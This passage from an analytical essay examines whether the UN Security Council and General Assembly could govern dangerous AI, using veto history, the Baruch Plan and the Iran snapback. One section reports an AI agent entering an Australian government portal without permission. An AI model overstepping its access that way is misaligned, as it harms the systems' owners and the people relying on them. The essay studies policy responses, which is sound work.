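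The Assembly gave itself a way round the veto in 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded South Korea that June, so the Council could recommend military help for the South. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began vetoing further action. On 3 November the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the resolution requires the Assembly to take up the matter at once and allows it to recommend "collective measures". Any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the call.

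Suppose an American or Chinese company was about to train a model that independent evaluators thought nobody could control, and its government vetoed a resolution to stop it. The General Assembly could meet the next day and recommend that every state stop supplying the company with chips. It did something similar in May 1951, when it recommended an embargo on arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea after China had entered the Korean War.

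But the General Assembly's recommendations under Uniting for Peace are not binding, so a government that ignored them and kept selling chips would not breach the Charter. The resolution also lets the Assembly recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a dangerous training run would be at most a threat to the peace.

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show when the procedure works. After Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and both countries had withdrawn their troops by the end of the year. The Assembly also told the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, but the Soviet Union ignored it. The outcomes differed mostly because of American pressure. The United States refused to help support the pound until Britain agreed to leave Egypt, but it would not risk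 a war over Hungary. In March 2022, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and it did not.

The Assembly has already outvoted great powers on AI. In 2025 its disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to approve a text on the dangers of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France, Russia and the United States opposed the text and could not stop it, but they own most of the world's nuclear weapons and remain free to ignore it.

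### The vote of 24 November 2026

On the day of Latvia's open debate in the Council, the Assembly's Second Committee voted on a Russian draft about the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee deals with economic questions and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, called for wider access for developing nations and excluded military uses. The committee passed it by 79 votes to 57.

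Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher number is more likely to be right because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, in line with the 183 and 184 that took part in two other votes EconoTimes reports from the same session.

Few of the objections concerned safety. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, apparently meaning open-source AI. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, lists excessive attention to open-source technology among the complaints that Moscow says it tried to meet. Ireland, for the European Union, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.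 Britain took the vote itself as proof that the text lacked consensus. Russia denied creating a duplicate process and accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology.

The vote divided both the permanent members and the candidates to join them. Nakanune, a Russian news site, lists Brazil, China and India among the states in favour, while Japan and the United States voted against. Mexico voted yes but asked other governments to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the 2027 Dialogue. This weakens the fairness case for the Assembly. Under the founding resolution, the UN secretariat is expected to support both bodies "within existing resources", and delegates' travel depends on voluntary donations, so a poor country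 may have an equal vote but be unable to afford to attend the discussion beforehand.

Giving each state one vote does not guarantee agreement. The 79 states that supported Russia's draft were about 41 per cent of the UN's members, and the draft would have needed 91 votes if the two-thirds rule for peace and security had applied. Yet the same states, with the same voting rights, had created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus fifteen months earlier. In July 2024 a Chinese text on helping developing countries gain access to AI had the support of 140 countries, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. Equal votes therefore explain neither the consensus nor the split. Spain and Costa Rica had steered the 2025 negotiations towards a text that everyone could accept, whereas Russia pressed its draft to a vote over the objections of 57 governments, many of which have backed Ukraine against Russia.

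This was a dispute about development and procedure, so it is weak evidence of how the Assembly would vote on a ban on AI-designed pathogens. Such a narrow text might well pass almost unanimously. The Russian draft goes to the full Assembly in December 2026. Even if it passed, it would be another recommendation and would bind nobody.

### The argument for national control

The American position is partly about who should hold power. According to Newsday, a US delegate told the Assembly in February 2026 that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes could influence. That worry has some basis, since Belarus, North Korea and Russia sponsored a text on AI governance.

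The more general argument is that national governments are better at regulating AI. A regulator has to hire people who understand the technology, get access to the companies, and punish those that lie. The United States can subpoena a laboratory in San Francisco, fine it or prosecute its managers, and the UN can do none of this. Chesterman agrees that states have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but adds that a few private companies make many of the important decisions, including what they build and when they release it.

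National governments can also act faster. Nearly seventeen months passed between the promise of a scientific panel and the start of its members' terms, and the panel issues only one report a year. A national regulator with the power to act could change a testing requirement in days. Letting countries try different rules also has some merit, because nobody yet knows which ones work. If Britain's testing regime misses a danger that Japan's catches, Britain can copy Japan, whereas a bad global rule would fail everywhere at once and take years to amend.

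These are good reasons to want strong national regulators, but they don't show that a government will create one. According to Arab News, Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and would watch it through the Department of Justice. Policy can also change with leaders or mood. Chesterman notes that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park led to AI safety institutes on several continents, and that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs.

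### Harm abroad and votes at home

The main objection is that a national regulator answers to its own citizens, while an engineered pathogen or an escaped AI agent can harm people anywhere. Suppose, for example, that a safety rule would cost American companies C dollars a year and prevent expected harm worth H dollars, spread evenly over the world's people. The world gains if H is greater than C, but if Americans are a share s of the world's population, they gain only if s × H is greater than C.

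Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity. If the rule costs $2 billion, it benefits the world if it prevents more than $2 billion of harm, but a regulator that counts only American losses will reject it unless it prevents more than $50 billion. Between those two figures, Americans would, on balance, choose to let the world bear the harm.

Above $50 billion the objection weakens, because Americans would want the rule for their own sake. A catastrophe that might kill a large part of humanity is far above that threshold, so even a purely self-interested government would regulate strictly if it took the danger seriously. Doubt about the danger can stop it, as can the fear that a rival will overtake it, which greatly raises C. Companies can add to that fear by threatening to move to a more permissive country. National control can't solve this problem unless the rival regulates too, which is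 why the United States is talking to China even as it rejects global governance.

Advice to build national expertise also helps some countries much more than others. Zambia could train excellent evaluators, and they might help its hospitals withstand a cyberattack, but they would have no right to enter a laboratory in California. International law offers victims some recourse. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farms in Washington State, on the principle that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another. But Canada had agreed to the tribunal, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Compensation would also be of little use after a pandemic.

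### When a leading state refuses

If the United States or China decided to build a system that the rest of the world thought too dangerous, the strongest measure the General Assembly could take would be to recommend an embargo, which states would be free to ignore. An embargo could hurt China, which has relied on foreign machines to make advanced chips, but the United States and its allies already restrict those exports without the Assembly. An embargo against the United States would probably fail. American companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American protection, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

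The Assembly could instead convene a conference to write a treaty. It did this for nuclear weapons in 2017, when 122 states voted for a complete ban. The ban came into force in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The United States or China would probably also refuse to join an AI treaty written over its objections. Such a treaty might still make dangerous development less respectable, and perhaps discourage investors and engineers, but that pressure would work too slowly to be much use against a company that is months from finishing a model.

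Outsiders have even less recourse under national control, since under the American position a state has the right to refuse limits on its own companies. Only that state's courts, legislature and voters could stop it, and voters in China cannot remove their government.

The Council could do no better against either veto-holder, but it has an advantage in dealing with other states. If a company moved its training runs to a small state with no AI law, the Assembly could only ask that state to intervene, and the United States could press it to act but would have no legal authority there. The Council could order the state to shut the project down if none of the five permanent members wanted the project to continue.

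## Has the veto blocked action on dangerous technologies?

Critics of the Security Council often say that it is useless when the danger comes from a permanent member or its ally, because that member will veto any response. The published lists of vetoes include no draft on AI, so the evidence has to come from chemical and nuclear weapons and, to a lesser extent, climate change. That evidence mostly supports the critics when the danger comes from a permanent member itself, but it is mixed when the danger comes from an ally. China and Russia voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017, and Russia helped to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. Later, one or both of them blocked further measures against the same two governments.

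### Eighteen vetoes or fifteen

In October 2026 India's ambassador, Harish, said that permanent members had used the veto 18 times between April 2022 and 2024, up from four in the previous two years (News India Times, *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*). He wanted to show that the General Assembly's debates on each veto, which began in 2022, had not deterred any of them from using it.

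The figure of 18 is right if it counts negative votes rather than vetoed drafts. The UN's official list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* table of vetoes, has fifteen vetoed drafts between 26 April 2022 and the end of 2024. China and Russia both voted against three of them, which makes eighteen negative votes.

The figure of four is harder to match. In the two years before 26 April 2022, the list has five vetoed drafts and seven negative votes. Permanent members vetoed four drafts in the calendar years 2020 and 2021, so Harish may have compared votes in one period with drafts in another. On a consistent count of drafts, the rate roughly doubled, from 2.5 a year to about 5.6, whereas his figures suggest that it more than quadrupled.

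An earlier Indian count is better supported. In April 2026, the Permanent Mission of India counted 24 vetoes on 20 drafts since the Assembly's reform. This matches the table in the United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), which has since been updated. The table includes vetoed amendments, which the library's list omits for these years.

By the usual convention, which the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) sets out, a permanent member's "no" is a veto only if the draft has enough support to pass otherwise. Newspapers sometimes use the word more loosely. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* describes an American vote in March 2026 against a draft that had only four votes in favour and would have failed anyway.

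The subjects of the fifteen drafts matter more for AI than their number. Only three concerned a dangerous technology, two of them about North Korea's weapons and one about weapons in orbit. Of the rest, seven concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and five dealt with Syria, Ukraine, Mali and Sudan.

### Ten vetoes on weapons and climate

The table below adds the Syrian vetoes of 2017, a climate veto and the most recent case. The votes up to 2024 come, with one correction, from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025), a table on a website about the Council's procedure. The climate draft received twelve votes in favour, not the thirteen printed there, which would bring the total to sixteen votes in a Council of fifteen.

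| Date | What the draft would have done | For, against, abstaining | Vetoed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | 9–3–3 | China, Russia |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemn a sarin attack and press Syria for its flight records | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 October 2017 | Extend the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria by a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
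| 16 November 2017 | Extend the same inquiry by a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend it by thirty days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 13 December 2021 | Make climate change part of the UN's work on preventing conflict | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 26 May 2022 | Tighten sanctions on North Korea after missile launches | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 28 March 2024 | Extend the panel monitoring North Korean sanctions by a year | 13–1–1 | Russia |
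| 24 April 2024 | Call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran by a year | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |

Russia vetoed all ten drafts, and the United States vetoed none. The lack of American vetoes offers little reassurance for AI governance, because none of these drafts would have restricted an American technology or company.

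Russia's vetoes on Syria ended an inquiry that Russia had helped to create. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a team to establish who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. Its members came from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The team blamed Islamic State for some attacks and the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for others. In October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, two days before the team reported on a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia said that Council members should read the findings first.

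The report blamed the Syrian government. Russia then argued that the inquiry was fundamentally flawed, partly because the investigators had never visited the town. That criticism had some basis, although the investigators had stayed away for their own safety. But Russia also vetoed Japan's proposal for a thirty-day extension, which would have given members time to discuss improvements.

The American draft of May 2022 on North Korea would have cut the country's permitted imports of crude oil from four million barrels a year to three million and frozen the assets of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. China said that more sanctions would hurt ordinary people and make talks harder, and Russia called them a dead end. In March 2024 Russia alone ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions. It complained that they repeated Western claims, and it wanted the Council to set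 an end date for the sanctions. Russia also had an unstated motive, since the experts were examining reports of its trade in North Korean missiles. Britain's ambassador has accused Russia of using these missiles in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

Russia's veto of a resolution on nuclear weapons in space is the closest parallel to a future case about American or Chinese AI, because Russia may have been developing the technology the resolution addressed. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. The United States and Japan then drafted a text that repeated an existing treaty ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Russia dismissed the draft as a political stunt and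 said it wanted a ban on all weapons in space. Its amendment calling for one won seven of the nine votes it needed. Russia's stated position was therefore stricter than the text it vetoed, and a government could use the same tactic on AI by rejecting a modest safety rule on the grounds that it does not go far enough.

Russia had no ally to protect when it vetoed Ireland and Niger's draft resolution on climate change. The draft would have had the UN take account of climate change when it tries to prevent wars, and would have imposed no sanctions. Russia objected that it would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India, then an elected member, also voted no because it thought climate belonged in the UN climate talks, where every state has a seat. A permanent member that wants the Council to stay out of AI could similarly argue that AI belongs in the Assembly's Global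 Dialogue.

The most recent veto followed a dispute over whether UN sanctions on Iran had lawfully returned in 2025. China and Russia, which say they had not, vetoed a US proposal for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Russia's ambassador told the Council that the panel had no legal basis. Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

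Five of these ten drafts would have kept investigators or monitors at work. The underlying rules stayed in force each time, so Syria still had to give up chemical weapons and the sanctions on North Korea remained binding. Those sanctions have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The mandate of the panel monitoring them expired every year, so Russia could end it with one veto. If the Council ever required states to control their AI developers, a veto would probably be more likely to end the inspections than the requirement. A permanent mandate would protect inspectors better, but China, Russia or the United States might then refuse to approve any.

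### When the same governments agreed

North Korea has been China's treaty ally since 1961. Even so, the Council voted unanimously to impose sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and every vote to tighten them through December 2017 was also unanimous. By then the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron and seafood and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. Most of that trade was with China, so China voted to restrict its own companies as well as its ally.

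The agreement on Syria came in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States was preparing to bomb Syria in response. American and Russian negotiators worked out an alternative in Geneva, and on 27 September the Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Ships took the last of the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes out of the country the following June. Russia had vetoed three drafts on the Syrian war in the two years before the agreement, and it vetoed another in May 2014, while the ships were still collecting the chemicals.

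This was a real achievement, but an incomplete one. Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on to use sarin and chlorine.

In both agreements, the Council made a threat that it did not carry out. In the 2013 resolution, it promised to impose Chapter VII measures if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. In the last of the North Korean resolutions, it promised to restrict oil further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. China and Russia voted for both. But they vetoed sanctions in February 2017, after the inquiry found that Syrian forces had used chlorine, and the oil cut in May 2022, after North Korea resumed its long-range launches. A resolution that threatened sanctions against states with reckless AI developers could fail in the same way, unless the sanctions took effect without another vote.

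### What separates the vetoes from the agreements

Alliance with a permanent member can't explain the difference, since Syria and North Korea appear in both groups. The size of the danger can't explain it either, because North Korea had a much larger arsenal when China and Russia refused new sanctions than when they first agreed to sanctions.

Worsening relations among the great powers explain more. Hathaway and Patrick (2024), in *Can the UN Security Council Still Help Keep the Peace*, summarised a workshop at which experts and practitioners noted that Russia had been unable or unwilling to set aside its quarrel over Ukraine to work on areas of common ground. That fits the vetoes of 2024 but not Russia's record between August and December 2017, when it voted for three rounds of sanctions on North Korea and vetoed the Syrian inquiry three times.

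The most likely reason for that difference is that Russia had more at stake in Syria, where its forces were fighting alongside the government that the inquiry accused. Sanctions on North Korea did fairly little harm to Russia's interests. By 2024 North Korea had become useful to Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia changed its vote.

The consequences of failing to agree also mattered. In 2013 the alternative to a resolution was an American attack on Russia's ally. In 2017 President Trump was threatening North Korea with "fire and fury", and China had good reason to prefer sanctions to a war on its border. There was no comparable threat at the time of the votes in 2022 and 2024.

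There are too few cases to separate these influences, and the governments that drafted the resolutions chose when to force a vote. Still, a permanent member's vote in these cases seems to depend more on how much the resolution would hurt its own interests than on whether the target is an ally. This suggests that the Council could act against terrorists equipped with AI, who threaten all five permanent members, and perhaps against a dangerous laboratory in a country allied with a permanent member, if that member was frightened enough.

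A permanent member could veto limits on its own developers. The official list of vetoes includes those by Britain and France over their attack on Egypt in 1956, by the Soviet Union over Hungary the same year, and by the United States over its invasion of Grenada in 1983. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

### What a count leaves out

Governments often don't table a draft they expect a permanent member to veto, so the most effective vetoes may not appear in the list. The obvious example is the Vietnam War, which *Untied Nations* (Chesterman, 2025) includes among conflicts that never reached the Council's agenda or were kept from a resolution by a veto or the threat of one. After Ireland's term on the Council, its ambassador described a "pervasive, chilling effect" (United Nations, *General Assembly Holds First-Ever Debate on Historic Veto Resolution*). Participants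 in Hathaway and Patrick's workshop also thought the threat of a veto made elected members censor themselves.

The threat of a veto can also weaken a resolution that passes. In September 2017 the United States first proposed a complete oil embargo on North Korea and a freeze on the assets of its leader, Kim Jong Un. It dropped both to win Chinese and Russian votes. The final text passed unanimously, so a count of vetoes would not include this case.

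A count of vetoes also leaves out the "effective veto" that India says every member has in the Council's committees. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the Iran panel, but China and Russia rejected them, diplomats told The National. The Iran committee had no chair and could not work, because Council members had not agreed on who would lead their committees that year. According to The Tribune's *Veto should not be an instrument of narrow political expediency*, Harish said that members usually block committee decisions without explaining why. Outsiders might therefore never learn who had held up an AI committee's work.

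Counting vetoes can also exaggerate how much action the veto has blocked. The three vetoes on the Syrian inquiry in October and November 2017 were one refusal, repeated in less than four weeks. Sponsors may also press for a vote they know they will lose, in order to embarrass a rival. Russia accused the United States of choosing confrontation in this way over the Iran panel.

A count also cannot show what would have happened without the veto. All ten drafts in the table had at least nine votes, so they would have passed on the same votes. But China supplies nearly all of North Korea's oil, so Chinese officials would have had to enforce any oil cut adopted over China's objection. This is the problem of the outvoted state in Maggi and Morelli's model. Some governments might also have voted differently if their votes had been decisive, because they risk little by supporting a text that Russia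 is certain to block.

Other institutions sometimes did part of the work that the veto had stopped. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and those staff later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up a team to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. These substitutes are weaker, since China and Russia do not take part in the monitoring team and neither body can impose sanctions. But a list of blocked drafts still overstates the veto's effect, because others achieved some of what the Council would have done.

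### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI entered an Australian government portal. The harm was far from catastrophic, and Australia, a close American ally, would sensibly have taken any complaint to Washington or the company. But the system came from a permanent member's territory and the portal belonged to a foreign government, so the case helps show what the voting rules would allow after a more serious incident.

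Australia could probably get a debate if enough Council members supported it. It is not on the Council in 2026, but Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member bring a dispute, or a situation that might cause international friction, to the Council's attention. If the United States objected to the agenda, nine votes would override the objection. In January 2022 Russia objected to a meeting about its troops near Ukraine, but the meeting went ahead after ten members voted for it and Russia and China voted against. Australia's difficulty would be finding nine governments willing to vote against the United States over a portal.

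Suppose Australia then asked the Council to appoint a small committee to take evidence from OpenAI. The Charter does not list which matters are procedural, and governments have argued about it since 1945. At San Francisco, the sponsoring powers declared that the veto applied to any dispute over whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could therefore use a "double veto", voting against treating the proposal as procedural and then vetoing it as a matter of substance.

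The Soviet Union used a double veto in May 1948 to stop a subcommittee from hearing evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The tactic failed in September 1950, when the Council voted to invite the communist government in Beijing to a discussion of Taiwan. The rival Chinese government, which then held the permanent seat, claimed a double veto, but the Council's British president ruled the matter procedural and the ruling stood. (The United Nations repertory of Charter practice lists both decisions under the double veto.) In 1959 another president overrode the Soviet Union in the same way, and the Council sent a subcommittee to Laos to gather facts.

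So the outcome might depend on which country held the presidency that month and whether nine members would support its ruling. The precedents of 1948 and 1959 conflict on almost exactly the point Australia would need to establish. The United States supported the procedural view both times, so its diplomats would have to argue against their predecessors' position.

**Would the United States have to abstain on a recommendation?** Chapter VI of the Charter lets the Council recommend ways of settling a dispute peacefully. For instance, it might recommend a joint inquiry and ask OpenAI to preserve its records. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on such decisions. The United States would therefore have to abstain if it was a party to a dispute between the two governments.

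Washington could contest both conditions, and the Charter does not specify who would decide. If Washington apologised and promised to investigate, there might be an awkward situation but no dispute. It could also say that Australia's quarrel was with OpenAI, a private company. Australia would answer, citing the Trail Smelter case, that a state is responsible for failing to stop serious cross-border harm from its territory. Hathaway and Patrick note that it is similarly unclear whether a state that arms one side in a war is a "party".

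According to Security Council Report's *S/PV.7*, the Netherlands asked at the Council's seventh meeting, in 1946, whether parties to the dispute would vote. Britain abstained in 1947, when the Council recommended that Britain and Albania take their dispute over British warships hit by mines to the International Court of Justice. Since then, as Chesterman points out, permanent members have voted on Chapter VI resolutions, and even vetoed them, despite the Charter's reasonably clear wording that parties to a dispute must abstain. The United States would probably vote, denying that it was a party. If it abstained, the recommendation would still need nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members, and it would not bind OpenAI or either government.

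The United States could veto a Chapter VII measure even if everyone agreed that it was a party to the dispute. The drafters excluded enforcement from the duty to abstain because they thought it unrealistic to expect a great power to accept the duty there. In this case the Council would have no good reason to adopt such a measure, since an intrusion into one portal is hardly a threat to international peace. If a later agent shut down hospitals across Australia, the Council would have much stronger grounds to order OpenAI's systems offline, but the United States could still lawfully veto the order.

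## Can the veto be limited without losing the great powers?

In 1946 the United States proposed that no country, including itself, should be able to veto the punishment of states that broke atomic controls. The Soviet Union refused. In 2015 all five permanent members accepted a narrower limit, under which UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In 2025 the sanctions returned as the rule provided, but China and Russia refused to accept the result. These two cases are the best evidence on whether the great powers would accept a limit on the veto in an AI agreement, and how much it would achieve.

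### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. The authority would also survey the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. The nearest AI equivalent would be a UN agency that ran the largest data centres and had the sole right to train the most powerful models.

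The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. Baruch thought that a state which seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, leaving too little time for long arguments about punishment. He told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," but he wanted this exception to the veto for atomic energy only.

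Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone had a working system for checking on the Soviet Union.

The official record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) contains Gromyko's fullest case against Baruch's clause. He agreed that violators should be punished, but argued that the Charter required the permanent members to be unanimous on sanctions, and that a plan without this requirement would assume from the start that the great powers might cheat. The plan did assume this, which was reasonable because the great powers were the states most able to build a bomb. Gromyko also said that the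 inspection body could take some of its decisions by majority, so the two sides' disagreement over the veto was mostly about punishment. The American delegate, Warren Austin, replied that states might find a way to enforce the controls consistent with the Charter without depending solely on the Council.

By then the Commission had already adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals. The vote, on 30 December 1946, was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The report then went to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the majority's plan.

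### Would the plan have succeeded with the veto left in?

The veto probably can't be limited without losing the great powers. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs, so the Americans could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan. Many American officials supported international control only weakly, because they expected their monopoly to last for years.

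The Soviet documents support this view. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking one. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin's attention to the negotiations doesn't show that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

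Zaidi and Dafoe also describe the veto as "strategically irrelevant", because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Council's voting rule. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, had made this argument at the time. It is persuasive when the violator is a great power, because only other great powers could stop it. It is less persuasive for a smaller violator, since a Council order may lead dozens of governments to cut off trade they would otherwise have continued.

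The clause still did some damage. Baruch emphasized it so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise, and it let the Soviet Union defend the Charter instead of explaining its resistance to inspection. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, had warned about the second problem within days of Gromyko's speech. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), he called inspection "the basic issue" and thought the Soviet proposal would obscure it.

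One episode can't settle what would happen with AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But later writers have mostly drawn a lesson about fairness rather than voting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If they are right, China would probably reject a cap on training runs that American companies had already exceeded, with or without a veto clause.

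### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

Resolution 2231 found a way round Gromyko's legal objection. It endorsed the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran had negotiated it with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution lifted the UN's earlier sanctions but included a "snapback", which worked as follows:

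1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council that it believes Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council then has thirty days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. That resolution needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

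Normally a permanent member that wants to protect Iran can veto new sanctions. Under the snapback, it would need the Council to pass a resolution to stop sanctions from returning. Britain, France or the United States could block that resolution alone, as could any seven members by withholding their votes. The permanent members had agreed in advance to this way of handling a later disagreement, which left Article 27 unchanged and required no Charter amendment under Article 108.

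Britain, France and Germany used the snapback on 28 August 2025. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, above the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. The three governments also had to act before the resolution expired on 18 October. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

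On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution by six months failed a week later with the same totals. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. on 27 September, New York time.

China and Russia said they had not. They argued that the three European governments had skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes and had broken their commitments to Iran first. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in 2020. On 18 October China, Russia and Iran declared that resolution 2231 and the sanctions had expired. China and Russia have since blocked the panel of experts that would have monitored the restored sanctions.

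Their legal argument had some basis. The United States had left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In August 2020 it tried to use the snapback anyway, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States announced that the UN sanctions were back, and almost everyone ignored it.

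The outcome was different in 2025 because most Council members accepted the Europeans' right to use the snapback. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions within days. But China, which buys most of Iran's exported oil, did not accept that it had any new duty. The snapback removed the veto as a legal obstacle but did not change China's and Russia's reasons for opposing the sanctions.

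Some invented figures show why this matters for deterrence. A breach does not pay if

d × e × L > G,

where G is what the violator gains, L is what the penalties would cost it if everyone enforced them, d is the chance that inspectors detect the breach, and e is the share of the penalties that other states actually enforce. Suppose that G is $30 billion, L is $100 billion and d is 0.8. With full enforcement the expected penalty is $80 billion, which should be enough. If the violator's main trading partners refuse to take part and e falls to 0.3, the expected penalty is $24 billion and the breach pays. A snapback can stop a veto from reducing e to zero, but it can't make an unwilling government enforce the penalties.

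### Promises not to use the veto

Governments have also tried to limit the veto through promises, which are easier to obtain than a binding rule but also more likely to be broken. In 2013 France proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that the secretary-general decide whether a case qualified, at the request of at least fifty states. He also allowed an exception where a permanent member's "vital national interests" were at stake. France and Mexico turned the idea into a political declaration in 2015, and more than 100 states have supported it.

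The code of conduct that Liechtenstein and other small and medium-sized states launched that October is broader in that it also applies to elected members. Signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have signed, including Britain and France. China, Russia and the United States have not, so the only permanent members that have made the promise are the two that have not used the veto since 1989.

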